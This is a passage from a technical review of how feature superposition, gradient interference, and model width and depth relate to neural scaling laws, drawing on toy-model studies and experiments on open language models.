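Narrow models represented some of these identical features and dropped the rest. The share of represented features rose with width until, at a critical width, the model represented all of them. Guo and colleagues call the regimes below and above this width partial and full representation. The loss fell slowly with width below the critical width and approximately as 1/m above it. Even the narrow models represented more features than they had dimensions, so superposition was present at every width.

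The critical width comes from comparing the costs of dropping a feature and representing it. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it exposes its reading to noise, which grows with the number of active features k and shrinks with m, and it also adds noise to the readings of the other features. When k is large but much smaller than n, the two costs balance at a width of order

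k × ln(n/k).

For 10,000 features with 50 active, this expression is about 265, and the trained models represented all the features by a width of about 350. For a million features, it is about 500 with 50 active and 3,800 with 500 active. These numbers are only illustrative because real features differ from the toy model's, but they suggest that the number of active features matters much more than the total in determining whether a language model of ordinary width is past the transition.

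Above the transition, the loss is approximately proportional to (k²/m) × ln(n/k). One factor of k comes from the number of features present, and the other from the noise in each reading, which has a variance proportional to k/m. The logarithm comes from the negative bias. A model with more absent features needs a stronger bias to suppress false detections, and this bias also distorts the readings of features that are present. If k grows in proportion to the width, the error per active feature stays almost constant, consistent with the read-out formula in the previous section.

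Liu and colleagues found that loss rises in proportion to k, not k². They tested features that occur with unequal frequencies, with an average of 1 to about 7.5 active at once, whereas the theory of Guo and colleagues assumes that many are active at once. The results may therefore be compatible. In either case, the 1/m law describes models of different widths that have the same number of active features.

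Guo and colleagues also tested how much the learned arrangement of directions matters. In one control, they kept the directions random and trained only one length and one bias, both shared by all features. The loss followed a similar curve as the width changed. In another control, they let the directions change but required them all to have the same length, and the variance of the overlaps reached the lowest value geometrically possible. Training could still improve the readings by changing the shape of the noise, making large positive errors rarer in exchange for more negative ones, which the ReLU removes. This advantage disappeared as the number of features became much larger than the width.

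Unequal frequencies raised the critical width, because training represents the rarest features last. They also lowered the loss, because frequent features received more space and less noise. The transition was clear only for frequency exponents up to about 1. At an exponent of 2, vector lengths varied continuously even in narrow models, with no division between represented and dropped features. Word frequencies in natural language have an exponent close to 1, so if other features are distributed similarly, language models may be near the upper end of the range where the transition is clear.

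These experiments show that strong superposition can arise without a special optimiser, though the initialisation may have helped. Guo and colleagues gave every feature a random direction of length 1 before training, so each model began with all features represented, and training removed those not worth representing. Starting with very short vectors would be a stricter test of whether training leads a model to represent every feature.

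### Superposition and the speed of learning

Sharing dimensions may also affect how quickly a model learns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Without superposition, the student learned features one after another, and its loss fell as a power of training time, with an exponent that depended on the data and on the importance of each channel. When a bottleneck forced features into superposition, the exponent was about 1 regardless of the data or channel importance, and the student learned up to ten times faster.

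The features that shared dimensions were learned sooner, so interference may not be purely harmful. This result does not show that wider models learn cleaner features. Shi and colleagues note that the results on width and on training time concern different limits, each with its own assumptions.

Power laws in training time can also have other causes. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) analyses a toy version of a language model's final layer, which turns a hidden vector into probabilities for the next token. When the teacher's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, the student's loss falls as a power law in training time with an exponent of one-third. The student's weights point in roughly the right directions throughout, and training mainly makes them longer. With this exponent, training for ten times as long reduces the loss by a factor of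 about 2.2, compared with 10 for an exponent of 1. The exponent for superposition therefore may not apply to models that predict probabilities.

### What the toy models leave out

In the main experiments on width, features occur independently of one another. Elhage and colleagues consider correlations essential for understanding superposition in real networks, where many features tend to occur together or to exclude one another. Guo and colleagues tested a simple kind of correlation by making some inputs contain many features and others few, which raised both the critical width and the loss. But any feature was still equally likely to accompany any other, so the data had no pairs that tend to occur together, as "Christmas" and "December" do. There is no reason to expect the overlap between such features to fall as 1/m.

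The toy models also minimise squared error, whereas language models minimise cross-entropy, which penalises them for assigning a low probability to the correct token. Liu and colleagues argue that this does not change the exponent. They consider a hidden vector that points exactly along the direction of the correct token and expand the loss for small overlaps with the other tokens. The terms proportional to the overlaps mostly cancel, leaving a part that reflects which tokens are interchangeable in the data. The leading term that depends on width is the sum of squared overlaps, which again scales as 1/m. They also suggest that cross-entropy may encourage strong superposition, because pointing an unlikely token's direction away from the others helps keep its probability low.

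That argument assumes the earlier layers have already produced the right hidden vector. The toy model has no transformer layers and only has to return the features it received, not compute new ones. Liu and colleagues treat a language model's loss as the sum of a part that depends on width and a part that depends on depth, and their toy model addresses only the first.

Finally, the researchers fix the list of features before they vary the width, so a wide enough model can represent all of them and use any further dimensions to reduce overlap. If larger language models instead keep adding features from the long tail of internet text, and activate more of them in each input, their interference will fall by less than the 1/m law predicts, and in the partial regime it may hardly fall at all.

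## Overlap measured in open language models

The tokens in a language model's vocabulary are all known, unlike its features, so Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features and measured how much the tokens' directions overlap in open models of different widths. Overlap fell with width roughly as the toy model predicts, and the loss fell at nearly the predicted rate. Both results are weaker evidence for the scaling argument than they look, because other causes could have produced the same numbers.

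### The rows of the output matrix

A language model ends with a matrix with one row for each token, and each row has as many entries as the hidden vector. A token's logit is the inner product of its row with the final hidden vector, and the higher that logit is relative to the others, the more probable the token. The rows therefore serve as feature directions, as the columns of W do in the toy model.

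Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that the models represent all their tokens, including rare ones, which indicates strong superposition. They scaled every row to length 1 and averaged the squared inner products over pairs of tokens. This mean overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They describe the data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line, so the paper gives no exponent for overlap itself.

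The exponent that they do give is for the loss. They fitted the models' losses on several text collections with

L = C/m^a + L′,

where C and a are the same for every model, and L′ is a constant that depends on the model family and the text. The fit has 18 adjustable numbers, and all but two of them are these constants. It gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. A second estimate comes from the Chinchilla models, whose loss falls roughly as 1/N^0.35. Because N grew as m^2.52 in those models, the exponent for width is about 0.35 × 2.52, or 0.88 ± 0.06. The measured token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1, for which the toy model predicts a width exponent of 1.

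Both estimates are close to 1, though each is about two standard errors below it. Wider models within a family usually also have more layers, so the fitted effect of width includes any effect of the extra layers.

### From overlap to prediction error

Liu and colleagues connect the two measurements through the expansion of the cross-entropy loss outlined in the previous section, where the hidden vector points exactly along the row of the correct token. If all rows have length 1 and the hidden vector has length s, the correct token has a logit of s, and any other token has a logit of s × c, where c is the inner product of the two rows. The cross-entropy loss is

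log(1 + the sum of e^(−s(1 − c)) over all other tokens).

If s × c is small, e^(sc) is approximately 1 + sc + s²c²/2. If the rows spread evenly in all directions, the sc terms mostly cancel, so overlap multiplies the sum by about 1 + s²/(2m). This raises the loss by an amount proportional to 1/m.

With 50,000 tokens and s = 12, the loss would be 0.268 without any overlap. Random directions add about 0.017 at a width of 1,024 and about 0.008 at 2,048. Doubling the hidden vector's length brings the entire loss below 0.00001 at both widths, so when only one token is plausible, a model can make overlap nearly harmless by lengthening the hidden vector. This calculation doesn't cover the more usual case, in which several tokens are plausible and the hidden vector has to give all of them suitable logits at once.

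Liu and colleagues measured the overlaps, losses and token frequencies. The derivation assumes that the earlier layers produce the correct hidden vector and that its length stays the same as models become wider. The fit assumes that the loss splits into a part that depends on width and a part that does not.

### What the fall in overlap shows

Because random directions also have a mean overlap of 1/m, a newly initialised output matrix would show the same trend before any training.

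The trained models could not have had much less overlap either. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the Welch calculation puts the lowest possible mean at 92% of 1/m, so training could change the mean appreciably only by clustering the rows, which would raise it. The measurement therefore shows that training does not cluster the rows enough to cancel the effect of width. This matters because the derivation assumes that directions spread evenly, as Shi and colleagues also point out. The measurement does not show that larger models learn a better arrangement.

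The mean could also hide overlap between related tokens. If each token had 50 close relatives, with inner products of 0.3 that did not shrink as the model became wider, these would add 0.00009 to the mean, raising it by only 9% at a width of 1,024 but by about 74% at 8,192. A large amount of such overlap should therefore have been visible in the widest models, but a smaller amount could be indistinguishable from noise.

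A more serious problem is that the number of tokens does not grow with the model. The tokenizer fixes the vocabulary before training, so a wider output matrix has more dimensions for the same tokens. The scaling argument was never in much doubt for this case. The open question is whether larger models add abstract features in their middle layers and activate more of them in each input, and measurements of the output matrix can't answer it. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the measurements support an interpretation of the output matrix but do not identify what drives the loss throughout the network.

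They also see the matching exponents as a reason for further tests, such as checking whether interference predicts how the loss changes when feature statistics change. Models that read text byte by byte would allow another test. These models have only 256 possible tokens, so one wider than 256 can give every token its own dimension. If crowding in the output matrix were the main cause of the 1/m law, the law should break down at about that width.

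### Separating width from depth

Some of the gap between the measured exponents and 1 may come from depth. The three researchers who made the original measurements examined this with a fourth author in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026). They fitted the Chinchilla losses with separate terms for width, depth and the amount of training data, using 203 data points after excluding the 40 with the highest losses, most of which came from models early in training.

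| Models and method | Width exponent | Depth exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Four open families, width term only | 0.91 ± 0.04 | not fitted |
| Chinchilla, converted from parameter count | 0.88 ± 0.06 | not fitted |
| Chinchilla, separate width and depth terms | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| The same, with two layers subtracted from the depth | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |

The last three rows are all based on the Chinchilla models, so they are not independent confirmations. The researchers repeated the fit on 200 random resamplings of the data and got an average exponent of about 1 for both width and depth. The depth exponent varied by only 0.02 between resamplings, far less than the margin of 0.3 in the table. The wider margin is safer to use until someone explains the difference.

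The width exponent moves closer to 1 when depth has a separate term, and a rough calculation shows why. In the Chinchilla models, the number of layers grew with width m roughly as m^0.67, so a loss term inversely proportional to the number of layers falls roughly as 1/m^0.67. If width accounts for two-thirds of the combined loss and depth for one-third, the combined exponent is about 0.89, close to the 0.88 in the table.

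The researchers attribute the depth term to averaging. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turn the hidden vector by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turn it by about 26 degrees, a pattern that held for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each middle layer turns the vector less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and successive changes are only weakly correlated. In their explanation, many layers make similar estimates with partly independent errors. Averaging over ℓ layers shrinks the typical error as 1/√ℓ, and the loss, which depends on the square of the error, falls as 1/ℓ.

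They also trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network of the same width, so that no error came from having too few dimensions. When the larger network's layers had independent weights, the loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers in the small network, and the hidden vectors changed from layer to layer much as they do in language models. When the larger network's layers all had the same weights, the loss after full training fell as about 1/ℓ³. Extra layers can therefore reduce the loss without giving features more dimensions. The study does not explain where each layer's error comes from in a language model, and interference inside the layers could be one source.

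Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that the exponents are the same for a wide range of data and architectures. They propose

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀,

where D is the amount of training data and only the coefficients depend on the details. Their fits to Pythia and Chinchilla set the exponents in advance, so they show that the data are compatible with these values, though the earlier free fits came out close to them. They consider the width and depth evidence from Pythia less conclusive because its models span a limited range of sizes. A third family, Farseer, cannot separate the two effects at all, since its width is exactly proportional to its depth.

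The formula also gives the best ratio of width to number of layers for a fixed number of parameters. Since N ≈ 12m²ℓ, doubling the width requires a quarter as many layers, which halves the width term and quadruples the depth term. Their sum is smallest when the width term is twice the depth term. For the Chinchilla coefficients, this happens when the width is about 64 times the number of layers. Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio from about 20 to 180 keeps the reducible loss, L − L₀, within 5% of its minimum.

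Liu and colleagues (2025) expected depth to matter more for models above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mainly added layers. If so, a fit to smaller models provides little evidence about whether further growth will reduce interference.

### Explanations that do not need less interference

Most explanations of scaling laws that predate the superposition account start from a power law in the data. For example, the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues divides prediction into many skills. Larger models learn more of these skills, in order of frequency, and the loss comes from those not yet learned. If skill frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss, for the same reason as under weak superposition in the toy model. In this account, the loss can fall as models grow even if the skills already learned do not become any cleaner.

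If this explanation is right, the loss on a token that depends on a single skill should drop sharply once models are large enough to learn that skill, then change little. Under the interference explanation, the loss should fall gradually for both common and rare tokens. Both explanations predict a smooth curve when loss is averaged over all of a text, so total loss does not distinguish them.

Sharma and Kaplan offer another explanation, in which a network approximates a smooth function on data that vary in d independent ways. If N parameters let the network divide the data into about N regions and fit a linear function in each, the side of a region shrinks as 1/N^(1/d). The error of a linear fit is proportional to the square of the side, so the squared error falls as 1/N^(4/d). The Chinchilla exponent of about 0.34 would correspond to data with about 12 dimensions. This explanation predicts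 that the exponent changes with the dimension of the data, and it works even if all features are perpendicular to each other.

Both predictions conflict with Liu and Gore's claim that changes in the data mostly affect the coefficients. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on texts with different frequency distributions. If the exponent changed with the distribution, that would support the skills explanation. If the exponent for width stayed near 1, interference and averaging would both remain possible explanations.

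Averaging is harder to rule out because it can give the same exponent. If a wider network contains more parts that estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the variance of their average and the loss both fall in inverse proportion to the number of parts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their depth study that several theories lead to a power law in width. Researchers would have to look inside the model to distinguish averaging from interference. Averaging requires redundant parts, so removing one should do little damage to any particular ability. Errors from interference depend on which other features are present, and should be larger for inputs that activate many features or closely related ones.

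More than one of these processes may operate in the same model. A larger model could both learn new skills and separate the old ones better, and a single exponent for the total loss would not show how much each one reduces the loss.

### Models of equal size and different shape

Katta (2024) argues in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* that scaling laws create a puzzle for superposition. Katta compares two models with the same parameter count, training data and loss. For example, model A could have a width of 1,024 and 44 layers, and model B a width of 2,048 and 11 layers.

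1. Early work on scaling laws found that loss depends very little on a model's shape if the number of parameters is fixed.
2. Since A and B have the same loss on the same data, they have presumably learned the same F features.
3. A has 45,056 dimensions in all its layers together and B has 22,528, so B must store twice as many features per dimension.
4. According to a result from compressed sensing, the number of features that a layer can store per dimension depends on how rare they are.
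5. B's features would therefore have to be rarer than A's, but the data determine how rare a feature is, and both models have the same data.

Katta concludes that if models with equal performance also learn identical features, superposition within layers cannot fully explain how models represent features. Katta suggests that capacity might grow with the square of the width, which would require a different form of compression, or that features might spread over several layers in a way that stores more of them than separate layers could. Katta does not claim to have a solution that fits all three ideas.

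The third step is the weakest because it divides the features among the layers, as if each feature existed in only one. In a transformer, each layer adds to the hidden vector it receives, so a feature can persist through many layers. If most features share the same hidden vector throughout, the relevant number of dimensions is the width, and B has half as many features per dimension as A, which is the opposite of what the argument requires.

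The fourth step also treats a limit as an equality. The result requires a width at least on the order of n × p × log(1/p), where n is the number of features and p is the probability that a feature is present, but models need not operate at this limit. If we ignore the unknown constant, the limit allows up to about 22 features per dimension when p is 1 in 100, and about 72,000 when p is one in a million. Two models well below the limit can therefore differ twofold in features per dimension even if their features are equally rare.

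Newer experiments also cast doubt on the first step. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models of 152 shapes across twelve parameter budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million. Among models with the same number of parameters, loss varied with shape. The best number of layers grew roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.46, so the best width grew only as the parameter count to the power of about 0.27.

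They also computed a measure that combines how strongly each model's output responds to small changes in its input with how much the responses to different inputs overlap. Within every budget of 10 million parameters or more, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the loss, but at 1 million and 1.6 million the correlation was slightly negative. Because the measure also depends on the strength of the responses, a low value need not mean less interference. Always giving the same answer scores zero, and in a toy model that Sun and colleagues trained on 40,000 examples, always giving the average answer had a slightly lower loss than the trained network.

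Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, report a much stronger preference for width. At about 7 billion parameters, their model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 reached a loss of 2.298, compared with 2.417 for one with 64 layers and a width of 2,816. Both shapes lie in the range that Liu and Gore consider nearly flat, and the deeper one is closer to their optimum. However, Fahim and Karim trained each model once and with the same peak learning rate, which may have suited the deeper models less well. They also give two sizes for the 64-layer model, 6.38 billion and 7.08 billion parameters. In a smaller comparison at a width of 512, increasing the depth from 16 to 24 layers raised the loss by 0.033, but increasing it to 32 removed most of that rise. The rise could therefore be noise between runs.

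These studies disagree about how depth and width should change as models grow. Sun and colleagues favour adding depth faster than width, Fahim and Karim favour adding width faster than depth, and Liu and Gore favour keeping the two in proportion. The first study used small models and the second relied on single runs, so their results don't settle the question.

Models A and B can have nearly equal losses without representing their features equally well. In the Chinchilla version of Liu and Gore's formula, using units where the best shape has a loss of 2 from width and 1 from depth, model A has a loss of about 2.8 from width and 0.5 from depth, for a total of 3.3. Model B has 1.4 from width and 2.0 from depth, for a total of 3.4. If the width term comes from interference, B has half as much interference as A, but having too few layers cancels the benefit.

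## Pretraining experiments on rare tasks and gradient interference

Nobody knows how often each skill or fact occurs in a language model's training text, so it is hard to tell why a larger model has learned something that a smaller one has not. Some researchers have therefore added their own tasks or facts to the training data, so that they know how often each one appears and can track what models of different sizes learn about it. These experiments mainly concern gradient interference, where training on one task undoes what the model learned about another.

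Huang and colleagues start from the scaling law L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. Unlimited data removes the last term, but a small model still has a loss of A/N^α above L₀. A large enough model gets below that level with limited data, so it must have learned something that the small one would never learn. With the exponents they use, 0.46 for parameters and 0.51 for data, the larger model needs to be only about four times the size if its developers split compute optimally between parameters and data. They treat this argument as motivation rather than proof because the law may not hold for unlimited data.

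### Ranking features by utility

To find out what the small model misses, Huang and colleagues analysed a simple network that learns several regression tasks at once. A shared layer compresses the input to m dimensions, and a separate linear read-out for each task predicts that task's answers from those dimensions. Each task depends on several input features, and all the features are perpendicular to one another, both within and across tasks.

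A feature's strength is how much of the variance in its task's correct answers it explains, and its utility is its strength multiplied by the task's frequency. Representing a feature reduces the average loss by its utility. The best network of width m therefore represents the m features with the highest utilities, regardless of task, and its loss is the sum of the remaining features' utilities, as in the toy models under weak superposition.

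Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the examples and a rare one 8%, and the j-th feature of each task has strength proportional to 1/j². The common task's features then have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.102, 0.0575 and so on, and the rare task's have 0.08, 0.02 and so on. The table shows which feature each extra dimension adds and how much of each task's variance remains unexplained.

| Width | Feature added | Utility | Common task unexplained | Rare task unexplained |
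|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, 1st | 0.92 | 39% | 100% |
| 2 | Common, 2nd | 0.23 | 24% | 100% |
| 3 | Common, 3rd | 0.102 | 17% | 100% |
| 4 | Rare, 1st | 0.08 | 17% | 39% |
| 5 | Common, 4th | 0.0575 | 13% | 39% |
| 6 | Common, 5th | 0.0368 | 11% | 39% |
| 7 | Common, 6th | 0.0256 | 9% | 39% |
| 8 | Rare, 2nd | 0.02 | 9% | 24% |

At width 3, the network learns three features of the common task and none of the rare one. At width 4, it learns its first rare-task feature, because that feature contributes 0.08, while a fourth common feature would contribute only 0.0575. A network of width 3 could have learned the rare task's three strongest features if trained on that task alone, so the obstacle is the data mixture rather than what the network can represent.

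Sharing a direction between two features never gives a lower loss than using it only for the more useful one. If the network turns a direction by an angle θ, away from a feature with utility u and towards one with utility v, the loss changes by (u − v) sin²θ. At width 3, turning the weakest common feature's direction towards the rare task raises the loss by up to 0.022. At width 4, turning the fourth common feature's direction the same way lowers the loss by up to about the same amount.

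The researchers checked the ranking by training networks on 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. When each task had only one feature, a network of width m learned the m most frequent tasks, almost exactly as predicted, for widths from 1 to 64. When the rarer tasks also needed more features, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps. When the researchers extended runs at six widths to a million steps, the tasks that had not fitted at 100,000 steps still did not fit.

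### How a rare task is learned and forgotten

The ranking describes the best final state, but a network has to reach that state through training. The rarest tasks appear in well under 1% of examples, so the network has to retain what it learns from one example of a rare task until it sees the next.

Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most 2√(λδ). Here δ is the part of those tasks that the network does not yet explain, weighted by frequency, and λ is the highest utility among the tasks' features. Cutting δ to a quarter halves this limit. Once a network has learned the common tasks well, δ is small, so their updates are weak.

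This is an upper limit, and it does not alone explain why narrow networks forget. In the example above, a network of width 3 that has converged on the three best common features leaves 17% of the common task unexplained. Its common-task gradient is still zero, because no small change to the network would reduce that error. Narrow and wide networks begin to differ when a rare example pushes them away from a point where this gradient is zero.

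The smallest case has one neuron and two features, one common and one rare. Suppose an update on the rare task has turned the neuron by a small angle θ from the common feature towards the rare one. Each later update on the common task reduces the angle by about 2ηθ, where η is the learning rate, so G updates multiply it by about e^(−2ηG). With a learning rate of 0.01, 14% of the angle is left after 100 common updates and 0.2% after 300. By the next rare example, the neuron has almost returned to its original direction.

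In a wider network, the rare feature competes with a weaker common feature. If that feature is a hundredth as strong, so is the pull back towards it, and the same calculation leaves 94% of the angle after 300 updates. The network therefore retains most of what it learned from one rare example when the next arrives, so learning can accumulate. In a simulation with the common task in 90% of the examples, that task took over the neuron in a one-neuron network, but with two neurons, each specialised in one task.

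They then tested retention in the full set of 32 tasks by changing how the rarest one, about 0.06% of the data, was spread over training. They withheld it for G steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. At the longest gap, 1,280 steps, about 390 of the 512 examples in that batch belonged to the rare task. They measured how well the network had learned the task by how much of the task's variance the shared layer captured beyond what a random layer would.

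In narrow networks, this signal jumped after each injection and then fell back almost to zero. In wide networks, most of the signal lasted until the next injection, and it built up over training. Longer gaps between injections lowered the final signal at every width, but much more steeply in narrow networks. The frequent tasks were largely unaffected.

Longer gaps also meant fewer updates on the rare task, since one batch at a gap of 1,280 steps held as many rare-task examples as twenty batches at a gap of 64. The optimiser limits the size of each update, so the network probably learns less from that one batch than from the twenty. Part of the effect of longer gaps may therefore not be due to forgetting. This does not affect the comparison between widths at the same gap, or the measured decay between injections.

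None of this requires features to overlap. The read-outs are linear, and as in the toy model without a ReLU, a linear network gains nothing from superposition. Narrow and wide networks of this kind both end up with m perpendicular features, so neither has any pairwise overlap. The narrow network has a smaller m, and it has more gradient interference while it learns its features. Less gradient interference in a larger model is therefore not evidence that its finished representation has less overlap.

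### Rare tasks in OLMo models

Huang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OLMo, a family of open language models. They trained models with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and widths from 64 to 4,096, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. All but the smallest had 16 layers, so differences among the other four come from width rather than depth, unlike in most families of open models.

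The researchers inserted one of two artificial tasks into this text. They picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first has the lower value. For example, "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze", because "pony" stands for "true". In the addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two, with 100 subtracted if the sum reaches 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers trained the models on half of them and used the other half to test whether the models had learned the order or arithmetic instead of memorising the pairs.

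Task frequency ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is one example in every ten batches. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, each training pair of the comparison task appears about ten times in a full run of 50,000 batches.

Larger models learned rarer tasks and did better on both the training and the unseen pairs. In the addition task, only the larger models showed grokking, and only at the higher frequencies. Grokking is a late, sudden improvement on unseen examples after a model has memorised the training ones.

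The effect of model size depended on the task's frequency. The researchers plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary text. At frequencies from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of all sizes followed about the same curve, so larger models learned the task sooner, but at a similar loss on ordinary text. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the smaller models left the curve one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off while their loss on ordinary text continued to fall. The utility ranking predicts this for a task that is too rare for a given width, and faster learning alone is a less likely explanation here than at the higher frequencies.

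The researchers also varied the spacing of the comparison task examples while keeping their overall frequency fixed, injecting them in every batch or saving them up to inject together every 10, 20, 50 or 100 batches. The longest gaps raised the loss on the task, while shorter ones made almost no difference. When examples came every 100 batches, larger models retained more of what they had learned from each injection.

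The researchers also looked for the features behind these abilities. For the comparison task, they searched for a direction in the hidden vector that encodes a token's rank. They replaced the component along a candidate direction in one example's hidden vector with the component from another example, then checked whether the model's answer changed as if the token itself had been swapped. One direction in the first layer passed this test 96% of the time, so the model uses the ranking to produce its answer. For the addition task, they counted Fourier modes, which are wave-like patterns in how the hidden vector varies with the sum. Earlier studies had found these modes in networks that learned modular addition. The count included only modes that explained more than about 4% of the variance in a layer.

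Larger models acquired these features faster, as did models that saw the task more often, and models with these features tended to be highly accurate on unseen pairs. For addition, the comparison between sizes is slightly unfair to the smallest model, because the count includes modes from all layers and that model has half as many layers. For the comparison task, the researchers looked for the ranking in the 50 directions along which hidden vectors vary most. These directions cover most of the space in the smallest model but only about 1% of it in the largest, so this measure gives wider models no built-in advantage.

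The experiment shows that wider models represent task features that narrower models miss, which supports the objection that models use extra width to represent more features. It did not measure how much these features overlap with the rest of the representation, so it does not show that the features in wider models interfere less.

The injected tasks are also unusual because they consist of unrelated words in an order the researchers made up, so nothing else in the text helps a model learn them. A rare natural task, such as answering questions in a rare language, shares many features with common tasks, so training on the common tasks may help a model learn the rare one as well as hinder it. All the models also used the same peak learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

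### Measuring gradient interference

To observe interference directly, Huang and colleagues compared gradients in the models with 20 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, injecting 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. They selected the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients on the task and used the average gradient over all 10,000 pairs as the task's reference direction. The cosine similarity between this direction and a training batch's gradient measures how closely the batch's push on those neurons aligns with the direction that improves performance on the task.

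| Parameters | Whole batch at injection | Ordinary text only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | swings widely between batches | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300 million | 0.04 ± 0.04 | not given |
| 1 billion | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the largest of the three models, gradients from ordinary text were almost perpendicular to the task direction, so training on ordinary text barely changed what these neurons had learned about the task. In the smallest model, the gradients were more similar to the task direction, which the researchers attribute to random collisions.

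However, the average similarity of 0.10 is positive, which means that ordinary text on average pushes the neurons in a direction that helps the task. An update undoes earlier learning only when the similarity is negative. The spread of 0.09 is better evidence of disturbance, because it is almost as large as the average and shows that the push varies widely from batch to batch.

Much of the difference in spread could come from geometry. A neuron's gradient has one entry for each dimension of the hidden vector, 192 in the smallest model and 2,048 in the largest. If the comparison used the same number of neurons in each model, the similarity between random gradients would be about 3.3 times smaller in the largest model, and the measured spread was 4.5 times smaller. The interference is still real, but this suggests that gradients, like the feature directions in the scaling argument, lie closer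 to right angles when there are more dimensions. The evidence comes from only three models, one task and a selected group of neurons.

A broader measurement gives a more complicated picture. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and followed the loss on individual tokens. They define destructive interference as

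1 − |sum of the changes in loss| / (sum of the sizes of the changes).

If the loss falls by 3 on one token and rises by 1 on another, the value is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. A value of 1 means that increases in loss on some tokens fully cancel the decreases on others.

Early in training, after about 5,000 steps, progress slowed abruptly in every model. Mircea and colleagues found that destructive interference rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 during this slowdown, which alone made progress ten times slower. At 0.5, improvements make up 75 of every 100 units of change and deteriorations 25, for a net gain of 50. At 0.95, the split is 52.5 to 47.5, for a net gain of 5. Individual changes also became smaller, but this slowed progress by a factor of only 1.5.

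After the slowdown, gains and losses cancelled less in larger models, which therefore improved faster. Doubling the number of training steps reduced the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest. But when Mircea and colleagues applied the same formula to gradients and averaged over all parameters, larger models had more interference. They suggest that the average matters less than the number of parameters on which the gradients from different tokens agree, which was higher in larger models. This result does not necessarily contradict the OLMo measurements, which covered only the neurons most important to one task. Whether larger models have less gradient interference therefore depends on how one averages.

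Their figures also suggest that this effect can explain only part of the benefit of size. The loss gap between their own smallest and largest models was 0.89 when the slowdown began and 1.08 at the end of training. Most of the gap therefore existed before cancellation became severe, and the researchers trace much of it to larger gradients in the first 32 steps.

### Rare facts and a threshold in size

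The utility ranking and the cycle of learning and forgetting are separate explanations, but they can both operate at once. The utility ranking predicts that a model below a certain size will not learn a rare task however long it trains. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested this prediction on the learning of facts. They mixed invented biographies, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, into web text and trained models of the Pythia architecture on the mixture.

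When 320,000 biographies made up a fixed share of the training data, models below a certain size memorised almost none of them, while slightly larger models memorised most. This size threshold was lower when the biographies' share was higher. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing until the share exceeded about 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, a model of this size still had near-zero accuracy after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

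These shares are large, but each fact is rare. At 30%, each of the 1.6 million facts makes up about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the training data. Models with 410 million parameters, which trained on four times as many biographies, crossed their threshold between 30% and 40%, or about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per fact. A model six times as large could therefore learn facts that were about a quarter as frequent.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a knapsack problem, in which a model with limited capacity minimizes its loss by storing the information that reduces loss most per unit of capacity. This is close to the utility ranking, although they derived it from information theory rather than from a linear network. Neither explanation requires interference between stored features, since a model can fail to learn a fact when other information reduces its loss more for the same capacity.

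### Forgetting after pretraining

If larger models retain more between examples of a rare task, they should also forget less when developers train them further on new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found this in small models. The researchers pretrained models of different sizes on English until all had the same loss, then trained them on Spanish, and the larger models forgot less English. A model with 6 million parameters forgot more the longer it had been pretrained, which the paper attributes to a lack of spare capacity.

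A larger model needs less pretraining to reach the same loss, so the comparison between sizes also reflects training length. A model can also forget when it has spare capacity. In another experiment, Marek and colleagues taught a model with 2 million parameters four simple tasks in turn, and learning each one erased the ones before it. When they mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model itself had generated, the forgetting disappeared, so the model had room for all four. In their larger tests, this replay also reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. Most of their models had no more than 46 million parameters.

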